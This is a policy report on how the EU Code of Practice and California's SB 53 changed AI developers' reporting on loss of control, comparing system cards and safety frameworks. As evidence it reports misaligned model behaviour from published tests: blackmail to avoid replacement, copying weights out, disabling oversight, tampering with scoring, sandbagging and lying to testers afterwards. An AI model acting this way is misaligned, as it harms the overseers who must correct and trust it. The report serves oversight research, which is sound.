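# How the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 affected what AI developers report about loss of control

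## What developers publish about a model, and how to recognise a change

Companies that train the most advanced AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards surround it. They began doing this voluntarily, but two texts from 2025 gave part of the practice a legal basis. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July, offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September and took effect in January 2026.

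Both texts cover the danger that people lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most severe risks, calls this loss of control. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the same term in its opening findings and in its list of incidents that developers must report. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what developers have to assess, instead refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

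Some developers were testing for loss of control before the Code of Practice or SB 53 existed, so the term "loss of control" in a 2026 document is, by itself, little evidence of a change. The company may have run new tests, or it may have applied the legal term to tests it had published for years. Some documents may also omit the term but otherwise differ little from the company's previous one.

### The system card and the safety framework

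A system card accompanies the release of one model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces system cards to model cards, which were proposed in 2018 as short, readable documents explaining what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, later argued that documentation should cover the whole system because risk depends on the data and the product as well as the model. Developers now use "system card" and "model card" almost interchangeably, and few of the cards from leading companies are short. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a card of about 28,000 words, by the count of Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes chapters on health advice, false statements,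 resistance to users who try to break the model's rules, alignment and dangerous capabilities.

A safety framework is a company-wide standing policy on severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when the research organisation METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The company typically names a severe harm, such as a model helping an amateur to build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of skill at which a model could contribute to that harm. It tests its models against the threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stated safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve frameworks also set out when the company will hold a model back because its safeguards are not ready.

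The card then applies the framework to a particular model. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company treats the model as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and lists the corresponding safeguards.

The frameworks that METR compared most often covered weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, listed loss of control by name. Google DeepMind listed misalignment, which means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developer intended.

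Both legal texts build on these two forms. Henry Papadatos, in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), likened the Code's "Framework" to existing safety frameworks and its "Model Report" to model cards. He added that companies supplied model cards inconsistently at the time, and that many cards contained no safety evaluations.

People read these documents for different purposes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, draws on interviews to distinguish technical readers, who want to know whether they could reproduce a score, from regulators and other non-specialists, who need the same information in plain words (for example, that nobody recorded how the testers prompted the model). Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarises the company's cards for people who will not read the originals. Campaigners read to grade developers.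 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks than before, but criticises some for still lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads for news. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he remarks that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks just as one would expect, and he skips those parts.

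Regulators read the public documents too, but they also receive information that isn't published. Signatories of the Code send the EU's AI Office a fuller report on each model, and large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

### Capability and propensity

A propensity is a tendency to act in one way when another way is open, which is different from a capability. For example, a bookkeeper's knowledge of accounts is a capability that can be used to catch fraud or commit it, while the bookkeeper's honesty or dishonesty is a propensity. An exam can measure the knowledge, but to find out whether the bookkeeper steals, an employer has to check the bookkeeper's record or leave out some petty cash and count it later.

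The same distinction applies to deception by a language model. A model is able to deceive if it can make a reader believe something false when testers instruct it to and help it do its best. It is inclined to deceive if it misleads people without being asked to. The European Commission's chapter lists deception as both a capability and a propensity. Both terms describe what a model produces under stated conditions, so using them requires no assumption about an inner life.

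A model can score high on capability but low on propensity, meaning its tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest.

In a capability evaluation, testers push the model to do as well as it can, while in a propensity evaluation they give it a choice and watch what it does. Anthropic describes a propensity evaluation based on records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. The company asked its models to summarise the sessions, without asking about the hidden changes, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time.

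*PropensityBench* (2025) goes further in separating what a model chooses to do from what it is able to do. It gives a model simulated versions of dangerous tools that the model could not operate unaided, and counts how often the model chooses to use them. Under pressure, models frequently did. Because the test supplies the capability, a lack of capability cannot be mistaken for good behaviour.

In practice, a model's capability and its propensity each affect measurements of the other. Anthropic also tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. On one such test, when the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, against 49% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company attributes the gap partly to Haiku's often declining to try, so reluctance lowered a score that appears to measure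 capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a more worrying case, in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after testers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. It also notes that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests will get a propensity score that makes it look safer than it is.

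Evidence also comes from outside staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that stress-test a model. A card may therefore add evidence on propensity without any new tests, if it reports what the developer saw in real use.

### Why loss of control takes both

A developer loses control of a model when the model can put itself beyond correction and also acts to do so. A model might be able to copy itself to an outside server, hide its activity from the staff who supervise it and defeat their attempts to retrain it, but its developer stays in control if it never does these things. The developer also stays in control of a much weaker model that resists correction at every opportunity but does so clumsily, because the staff notice, stop it and retrain it.

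Nearly all the literature agrees that the risk of loss of control depends on a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, defines loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control, and distinguishes it from single acts of disobedience in a laboratory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that testers need to assess a system's propensity to use a dangerous capability if they want to know how likely that capability is to cause harm.

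The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a further condition, the setting in which a model is used. A model that handles customer complaints has fewer opportunities to cause a loss of control than one with access to cloud computing, where it might create new computing resources or send out copies of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws on the idea from criminology that harm tends to follow when motive, ability and the absence of effective control coincide. It also treats a model's skill at evading monitors as a separate factor.

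The motive can also come from a person. If someone instructs a model to undermine its overseers, the relevant propensity is its readiness to comply. This makes some well-known experiments hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This is good evidence that the models could do it, but weaker evidence about what they would do under ordinary instructions.

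Developers also separate capability from propensity in what they publish. They set the thresholds in their frameworks mainly by capability. If they publish evidence on propensity, it is usually in the system card, in a section often called the alignment assessment. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has one chapter on alignment, with tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users, and another on "preparedness", which assesses dangerous capabilities. This arrangement has no obvious place for a legal category that needs both capability and propensity. A developer could fill a section called "loss of control" entirely with tests of capabilities such as self-copying and automated research, without telling the reader how the model tends to behave.

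### New, relabelled or unchanged

A reader can judge whether a document has changed by comparing it with the same developer's earlier documents. It is new if it contains a test, result or argument that the earlier ones lack. It is relabelled if the tests are the same and the developer has only moved them under a new heading or added a cross-reference to the law. It is unchanged if neither applies. A single document can fit more than one category, since a model card may contain one new test and ten renamed ones.

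Comparing one company with another would mostly reflect differences in house style. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found large differences in what developers document. For example, Meta's material on Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and community governance, while OpenAI's material on GPT-5 included tests of deception and flattery. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

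A result counts as new if the developer had not reported that kind of result before. For example, figures from real internal use are new if earlier cards reported only staged tests. Rerunning an old test on a new model does not produce a new result in this sense, because every card contains fresh scores and counting them would mean that nothing could ever be unchanged.

A new argument is easier to miss than a new test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) observes that many evaluations report performance numbers without connecting them to loss of control. A developer who explains why certain scores make an escape unlikely, and when that reasoning would stop holding, has added a new argument even if no test has changed. Stating only that a chapter "addresses loss of control" does not provide that explanation.

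A heading can also suggest broader testing than the section contains. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for computer code, has a section headed "Propensities" that rests on one assessment, of honesty. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, is an addendum that refers readers back to the full Claude 4 card of May 2025, so a test missing from the addendum was not necessarily dropped, and one that returns in a later card is not new. To recognise a change, readers have to compare a document with everything the developer has already published.

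METR (2025) drafted an example framework that marks which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Matching phrases in the same way will show where a developer's document uses legal wording. This method cannot establish that the law caused a new test, since an alarming incident or a rival's example might have prompted the same addition.

In a hypothetical example of this sorting, a developer called Heron publishes a system card in March 2025. Under "Honesty", it reports that the model falsely claims to have finished a task in 8% of trials. Under "Autonomy", it reports that the model copied its own files to another server in 3 of 20 attempts when testers told it to try. In February 2026, Heron publishes a card for its next model with a chapter headed "Loss of control". The chapter opens with a reference to the EU Code and contains two results: false claims of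 completion in 5% of trials, and successful copying in 6 of 20 attempts.

The 2026 card's chapter on loss of control relabels two tests that were already in the 2025 card. Someone reading only the 2026 card would not know this, and would see a whole chapter on a risk that the law had recently named. Heron ran both tests the same way in both years, and the results changed because the model is different. The chapter's opening sentence does not explain what a 5% rate of false claims means for anybody's ability to shut the model down. The new label is still of some use, because readers now know which tests Heron thinks bear on the risk and can ask why there are only two.

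The chapter would count as new, specifically on propensity, if Heron had also tested whether the model tampers with a shutdown script when nobody has told it to. The argument would count as new if Heron had kept both old tests and argued from them, for example by showing that every copying attempt set off an alarm in time for staff to intervene. The 2026 card would count as unchanged, whatever its scores, if it had kept its "Honesty" and "Autonomy" headings and not mentioned the Code.

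## Before July 2025: reports of misaligned behaviour that no law required

Until the summer of 2025, American AI developers published safety results under voluntary promises. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) traces these promises to commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and to similar pledges in 2024 to follow a G7 code of conduct. Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes its own publication as consistent with the White House commitments.

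A developer that broke such a promise faced criticism but no legal penalty. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which appeared to break its pledges. Google had published a card by early May.

Developers already published some material on loss of control in these years, under names such as power-seeking, scheming and deceptive alignment. OpenAI relied mostly on outside testers, Anthropic wrote a separate chapter on the subject, and Google measured only its model's capabilities.

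### Outside tests of OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes an early test. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested the model for power-seeking, which means gathering money, computing power or influence because they help with almost any goal. ARC focused on whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system could earn more money and set up further copies when running on a cloud computing service with a small sum of money and an account that gave it access to a language model.

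The component tasks included phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not train the model further for these tasks, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need new experiments with the released version and with further training.

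ARC was measuring capability, but one episode also bears on propensity. GPT-4 asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode is evidence that the model could lie in this way, but OpenAI did not report how often it did so, and warned that it had picked the examples in the card by hand.

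OpenAI listed the ARC test of self-replication among twelve "safety challenges", after weapons, privacy and cybersecurity and before economic impacts. The card has no separate section for severe risks, so the same list also includes the danger that users will trust the model too much.

By December 2024, the outside evidence included rates of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI (2024) published results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for scheming, in the system card for o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Apollo defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the model's developers or users. Apollo gave o1 a task to carry out on its own and told it to pursue a particular goal strongly. During the task, o1 came across clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then adopt the intended goal, pursue its original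 goal openly, or pursue its original goal secretly.

When o1 found signs that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the oversight in 5% of trials. It tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 2% of trials. In a data-processing task, it secretly altered the data to favour its goal in 19% of trials. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, it almost always denied what it had done or invented an explanation. GPT-4o, an earlier model without the same written reasoning, did none of these things in the same tests.

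Apollo also ran the scenarios without telling o1 to pursue the goal strongly. Attempts to disable oversight fell to 1% or less, attempts to copy the weights fell to zero, and secret changes to the data fell to 6%. These figures are better evidence of o1's propensity to scheme than the first set, because the model was under less pressure. Apollo still designed the scenarios so that scheming would be the best strategy, and OpenAI warned that such situations do not necessarily resemble ordinary use. Apollo thought it unlikely that o1 could cause a catastrophe by scheming, because the model seemed too weak at acting on its own, but the tests did not measure that danger directly.

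OpenAI also ran its own test, in which another model read the reasoning and answers that o1-preview, an earlier version, gave to about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged any deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses. In around half of these, o1-preview imagined a rule against answering and withheld information because of it. In others, it supplied references that it appeared to know were invented. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose beyond satisfying the request. However, the monitor was a simple one and had been right on 92% of a small validation set, so it may well have missed cases.

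Both sets of results come before the chapter on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI reports on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy" under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the capability results and rated o1 a low risk for autonomy. OpenAI did not rate scheming separately or explain in the card whether Apollo's findings affected the autonomy rating.

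OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, has less of this evidence. It has no results from in-house monitoring for deception like that in the o1 card, and it gives no rates for Apollo's scheming tests, reporting only that the two models scored lower than o1 but still deceived people in some tests. In one test, Apollo gave the model a fixed computing budget and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit fivefold and later gave an administrator a false account of how it had finished the job.

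The o3 system card distinguishes capability from propensity more clearly than the earlier cards did. Apollo tested whether o3 could sabotage another AI model. OpenAI explained that the testers had explicitly instructed o3 to do so, so the result measures its capability for sabotage rather than its propensity.

METR found evidence of o3's propensities while measuring its capabilities. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a skilled human about an hour and a half, half the time. In roughly 1% of all attempts, METR detected reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. But in one exercise, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR warned that a model might also hide its abilities, and that testers might not be able to detect this from its outputs.

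Anyone using these cards as a baseline has to check which version they have. OpenAI added a chapter on monitoring the model's reasoning to the o3 card in April 2026, and the copy now online gives the wrong publication date, March 2024. Anthropic also revised its Claude Opus 4 card after release, but it lists the corrections at the front.

### Anthropic's separate chapter

In May 2025 Anthropic included what it called its first broad alignment assessment in the joint system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It looked for problems including hidden goals, deception, willingness to sabotage safeguards and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities. The largest source of evidence was an automated auditor, a model that talked to Opus 4 in staged situations and produced 414 transcripts for the final version. Staff across the company also tested Opus 4, and researchers reviewed its behaviour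 during training. Most of the tests covered only Opus 4, the more capable of the two models.

The new chapter included one kind of result that the company had already reported in the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, namely how often the model's written reasoning pointed to deception in its answers. The rate was 0.37% for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.15% for Opus 4.

Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals in Opus 4. The alarming results came from extreme situations. In the best known, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. The testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values.

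The 84% figure comes from a test in which Anthropic deliberately left Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

In other staged situations, Opus 4 made unauthorised copies of its weights. It rarely started such an attempt, but it generally continued one that the testers presented as already under way. Anthropic added training aimed at this behaviour only very late, and most of the behaviour remained in the released model. Anthropic said it did not treat the behaviour as an immediate threat because it believed its security would stop an attempt by a model of this ability, and because its tests indicated that the model generally did not start one.

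This is an argument about loss of control, although Anthropic did not call it that. It depends on the model's setting as well as its abilities and tendencies. Anthropic reasoned similarly in the chapter's overall conclusion. It judged that the problems did not amount to a major new risk because Opus 4 lacked consistent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred safe behaviour and was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own. When testers told it to do something harmful in secret during an ordinary task, it could do both, but a monitor could always see the harmful activity. The company added that greater ability and wider access could still make the model riskier than its predecessors, even if its tendencies were no worse.

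The chapter also includes an outside assessment by Apollo, which tested an early version of Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it traced partly to a training dataset it had left out by mistake and then corrected. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and based its belief that the behaviour had returned to normal on its own tests of similar scenarios. Its explanation is plausible, but the card includes no outside confirmation of it.

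Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4 recognised that it was being tested. An automated classifier found possible signs of this in 5 of the 414 transcripts, compared with 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same environments. Anthropic considered such remarks rare enough for the results to be informative, but acknowledged that it could not yet tell how far the remarks reflected a difference between behaviour in tests and in real use.

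The assessment is the card's fourth chapter, and the capability results are in the seventh. In one check that connects the two, researchers read samples of the capability test records for signs that the model was deliberately scoring low to avoid safeguards, and saw no such reasoning. The assessment had no comparable role in choosing the safeguards. Anthropic assigned its models to risk tiers, called AI Safety Levels, based on what they could do in the areas its policy covered.

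### Google's tests of ability

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports tests for the capabilities a model would need for "deceptive alignment", which means appearing to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Google divided these capabilities into stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the environment in which the model is running.

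In the stealth tests, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a devious objective and recorded whether it could achieve it without raising suspicion. The model solved 2 of the 5 challenges, succeeding in about 45% of attempts at one and 35% at the other, similar to human performance. The situational awareness tests required the model to reason about itself as a program in a particular setting and sometimes to change that setting. It solved 2 of the 11 challenges and never succeeded at 8 of them in 50 trials. Google concluded that the model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy.

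The testers gave Gemini the devious objective, so these scores provide no evidence about whether it tends to deceive when nobody asks it to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what companies test, also notes that Google's tests cover capabilities but not propensities, though it credits Google with a high level of detail and with releasing its tests publicly.

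Google had reason to consider the tests sufficient, because a model that cannot hide its actions and does not understand its situation is unlikely to escape its developer's control, whatever its tendencies. Google also set an internal alert well below the level of ability that would cause concern, so that a low score would cover models developed before the next round of testing as well. This reasoning works while scores are low, but if a later model passed the tests, Google would need to know whether the model tends to use the ability, and this card contains no evidence about that.

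Google included the tests in its capability results. They are the last of four areas in the final part of the card, after weapons, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. As with the other areas, Google defines the dangerous level and says whether the model had reached it.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Google could use this format because its framework already had a suitable category. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates version 2.0 of the framework to February 2025 and version 3.0 to September. The Gemini card quotes two thresholds from the framework's section on deceptive alignment. A model reaches the lower one if it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". It reaches the higher one if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs,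 including its written reasoning. These definitions describe almost the same danger as "loss of control", though they don't use the term.

The version of OpenAI's framework that the company applied to o1 had four categories, including model autonomy. OpenAI dropped autonomy when it updated the framework in April 2025, and the o3 card names three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is related to loss of control, because a model that can speed up AI research might also speed up the development of models that people cannot manage. But a test of research ability does not measure whether a model evades oversight, and scheming still had no tracked category.

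According to the Opus 4 card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, required tests in three areas: weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. The autonomy tests were mostly software engineering and AI research tasks, along with a survey of how staff used the model. Anthropic therefore had the fullest evidence on propensity, but none of these areas covered it.

The position of Meta and xAI is harder to establish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July, describes xAI's framework as a draft and urges the company to bring it up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The reviewers gave Meta's and xAI's frameworks a D+, the same grade as Google's, although Google's had a category close to loss of control. METR's comparison of December 2025 found loss of control by name in xAI's framework but not in Meta's. The Code had been public for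 five months by then, so the comparison does not show whether xAI adopted the term before the law did.

Of the three companies with detailed model documents, only Google named a danger very close to loss of control in its framework, but its model card had no evidence on how the model tends to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI published such evidence without a matching risk category. A later document that combined the two would be easier to follow, even if it contained no new test.

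### Company documents beside the draft Code

When the EU Code was being drafted, many companies had already publicly described practices it covered. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. They used the safety and security part of the Code's third draft, which contained sixteen commitments divided into individual measures. For each measure, they collected relevant passages from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

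Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They also list the parts of the draft for which they found fewer than three relevant quotations. They published the study on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, so it describes company practice before developers could respond to the finished text.

The finding makes relabelling possible for companies whose old documents already matched a measure. But five companies are fewer than half of those studied, so many may have had no matching passage for a given measure. Even a matching passage may only promise testing without reporting any result, and Stelling and colleagues state that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

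The Future of Life Institute applied a stricter standard to seven developers, using evidence from March to June 2025, and reached a less favourable result. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The institute urged Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish their evaluations in future model cards. One of its reviewers complained that even the leading companies usually did not explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure.

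The two studies are compatible. Many companies had written down some version of the measures later included in the Code, but few had published serious tests, and fewer still had explained what the results meant. Anthropic's argument about copied weights and Google's about its alert levels were early attempts to do so.

The table below sorts the developers by the evidence on propensity in the documents discussed here. "Propensity section" means the card had a separate chapter for this evidence, and "scattered results" means the evidence appeared among other material. Meta and xAI are listed as "none found" because the institute credited neither with substantive tests of dangerous capabilities, although it did not grade propensity evaluations separately.

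| Developer | Evidence on propensity before 10 July 2025 | Testers and place in the document | Nearest category in the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Propensity section | Anthropic's own tests and Apollo's, in a chapter before the capability results | Autonomous capabilities |
| OpenAI | Scattered results | ARC in 2023, then Apollo and METR, before the capability results in the o1 and o3 cards; OpenAI's own deception monitoring in the o1 card | Model autonomy, then AI self-improvement from April 2025 |
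| Google | None; capability tests only | Google's own tests of stealth and situational awareness, within the capability results | Deceptive alignment |
| Meta | None found | No substantive tests of dangerous capabilities | No loss-of-control category in METR's comparison of December 2025 |
| xAI | None found | No substantive tests of dangerous capabilities | Framework still a draft in July 2025; loss of control by name in December 2025 |

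## July to September 2025: what the EU Code and SB 53 say about loss of control

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Both require the developers they cover to assess the risk of loss of control, but neither requires them to tell the public how a model tends to behave.

### Who has to follow the two texts, and from when

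Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Code is a voluntary way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants. Companies have a reason to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, because EU regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that refuses has to prove its compliance some other way.

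The Safety and Security chapter matters only to providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk, and all three already had published model cards.

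Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the first signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains everything in the Code on loss of control. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are not on the Commission's list.

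These duties carried no penalties for the first year, so a document from late 2025 dates from before the AI Office could fine signatories. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and will begin a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties started, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

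SB 53 is compulsory. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Meta could decline the Code, but it must comply with SB 53 if it trains a model of that size. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary by a writer using the name tlevin.

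### Loss of control in the Code

Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost. It also lists possible causes, including both abilities, such as self-replication, and tendencies, such as a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

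Loss of control is one of the Code's four "specified" risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider all four, even for a model they believe poses none of them. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could come about, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of scheming before July 2025, but neither company's safety framework set thresholds for it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories, which, unlike its tracked categories, have no thresholds. For loss of control, the Code therefore required more of both companies than their own frameworks did.

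Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities that could lead to a severe risk. Several match behaviour that developers had already reported, including misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to goal modification. The list also includes collusion with other AI models and "lawlessness", acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. Other entries, such as discriminatory bias, have little to do with loss of control.

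The list has limited legal effect. Signatories use it to identify where a risk might come from, but the appendix does not require a separate test for each entry. For example, a signatory could discuss power-seeking in a scenario and then decide to assess it only by testing whether the model can copy itself.

The chapter also treats the model as a possible "insider threat", a term that usually refers to disloyal employees. Appendix 4.4 requires companies to protect against a model copying out its own weights or sabotaging their work. One example of such protection is running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in the Opus 4 card when it argued that its security would stop an escape attempt.

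### The tests that signatories have to run

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools. Because of the words "and/or", a signatory could read the measure as permitting tests of capability alone. Such a signatory might test whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor, find that it cannot, and run no further tests.

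Other passages make such a narrow programme harder to defend. The evaluations have to be "at least state-of-the-art", and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. By July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published propensity evaluations that bear on loss of control. A signatory that ran none would have to explain to the AI Office why its tests were at the forefront. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed test of one skill does not provide.

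However, the chapter's opening principles allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a risk. Google's argument from Gemini 2.5 Pro's low stealth scores might qualify, though it is debatable whether those scores "conclusively" ruled out the risk.

Even a developer that tests only capabilities has to address a model's propensity to deceive. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. It requires signatories to minimise the risk that the model deceives them during a test, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately scoring low). The glossary's definition of deception explicitly includes detecting a test and underperforming on it.

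But a developer can minimise sandbagging without measuring it. The appendix suggests fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. A developer could fine-tune a test copy of the model to perform as well as it can, get a reliable capability score, and never learn how often the released version would sandbag. The clause therefore doesn't guarantee any new evidence about the model's tendencies.

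Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the developer. They must work on each risk, so someone outside the company has to test specifically for loss of control. A signatory is excused if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing evidence as added uncertainty. The appendix gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Apollo and METR had already tested OpenAI's models for related behaviour. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported only the company's own tests of stealth and situational awareness, so the Code required outside testing that the card did not show.

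Under Measure 3.5, signatories also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The public may therefore learn about a model's propensities from these evaluators even if the developer publishes nothing about them.

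### Risk tiers that rest on capability

Signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers they set in advance. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for the four specified risks but allows other criteria for some other risks. Each tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. It "may additionally incorporate model propensities", so a framework that leaves propensities out still complies. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.

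If the tiers rest on capability alone, two models that are equally good at evading a monitor belong in the same tier and call for the same safeguards, even if one tries to evade it in one task out of a thousand and the other in one out of ten. The developer has much more reason to worry about the second model. A developer could separate the two by adding a rate of attempts to its definition of the tier, but Measure 4.1 does not require this.

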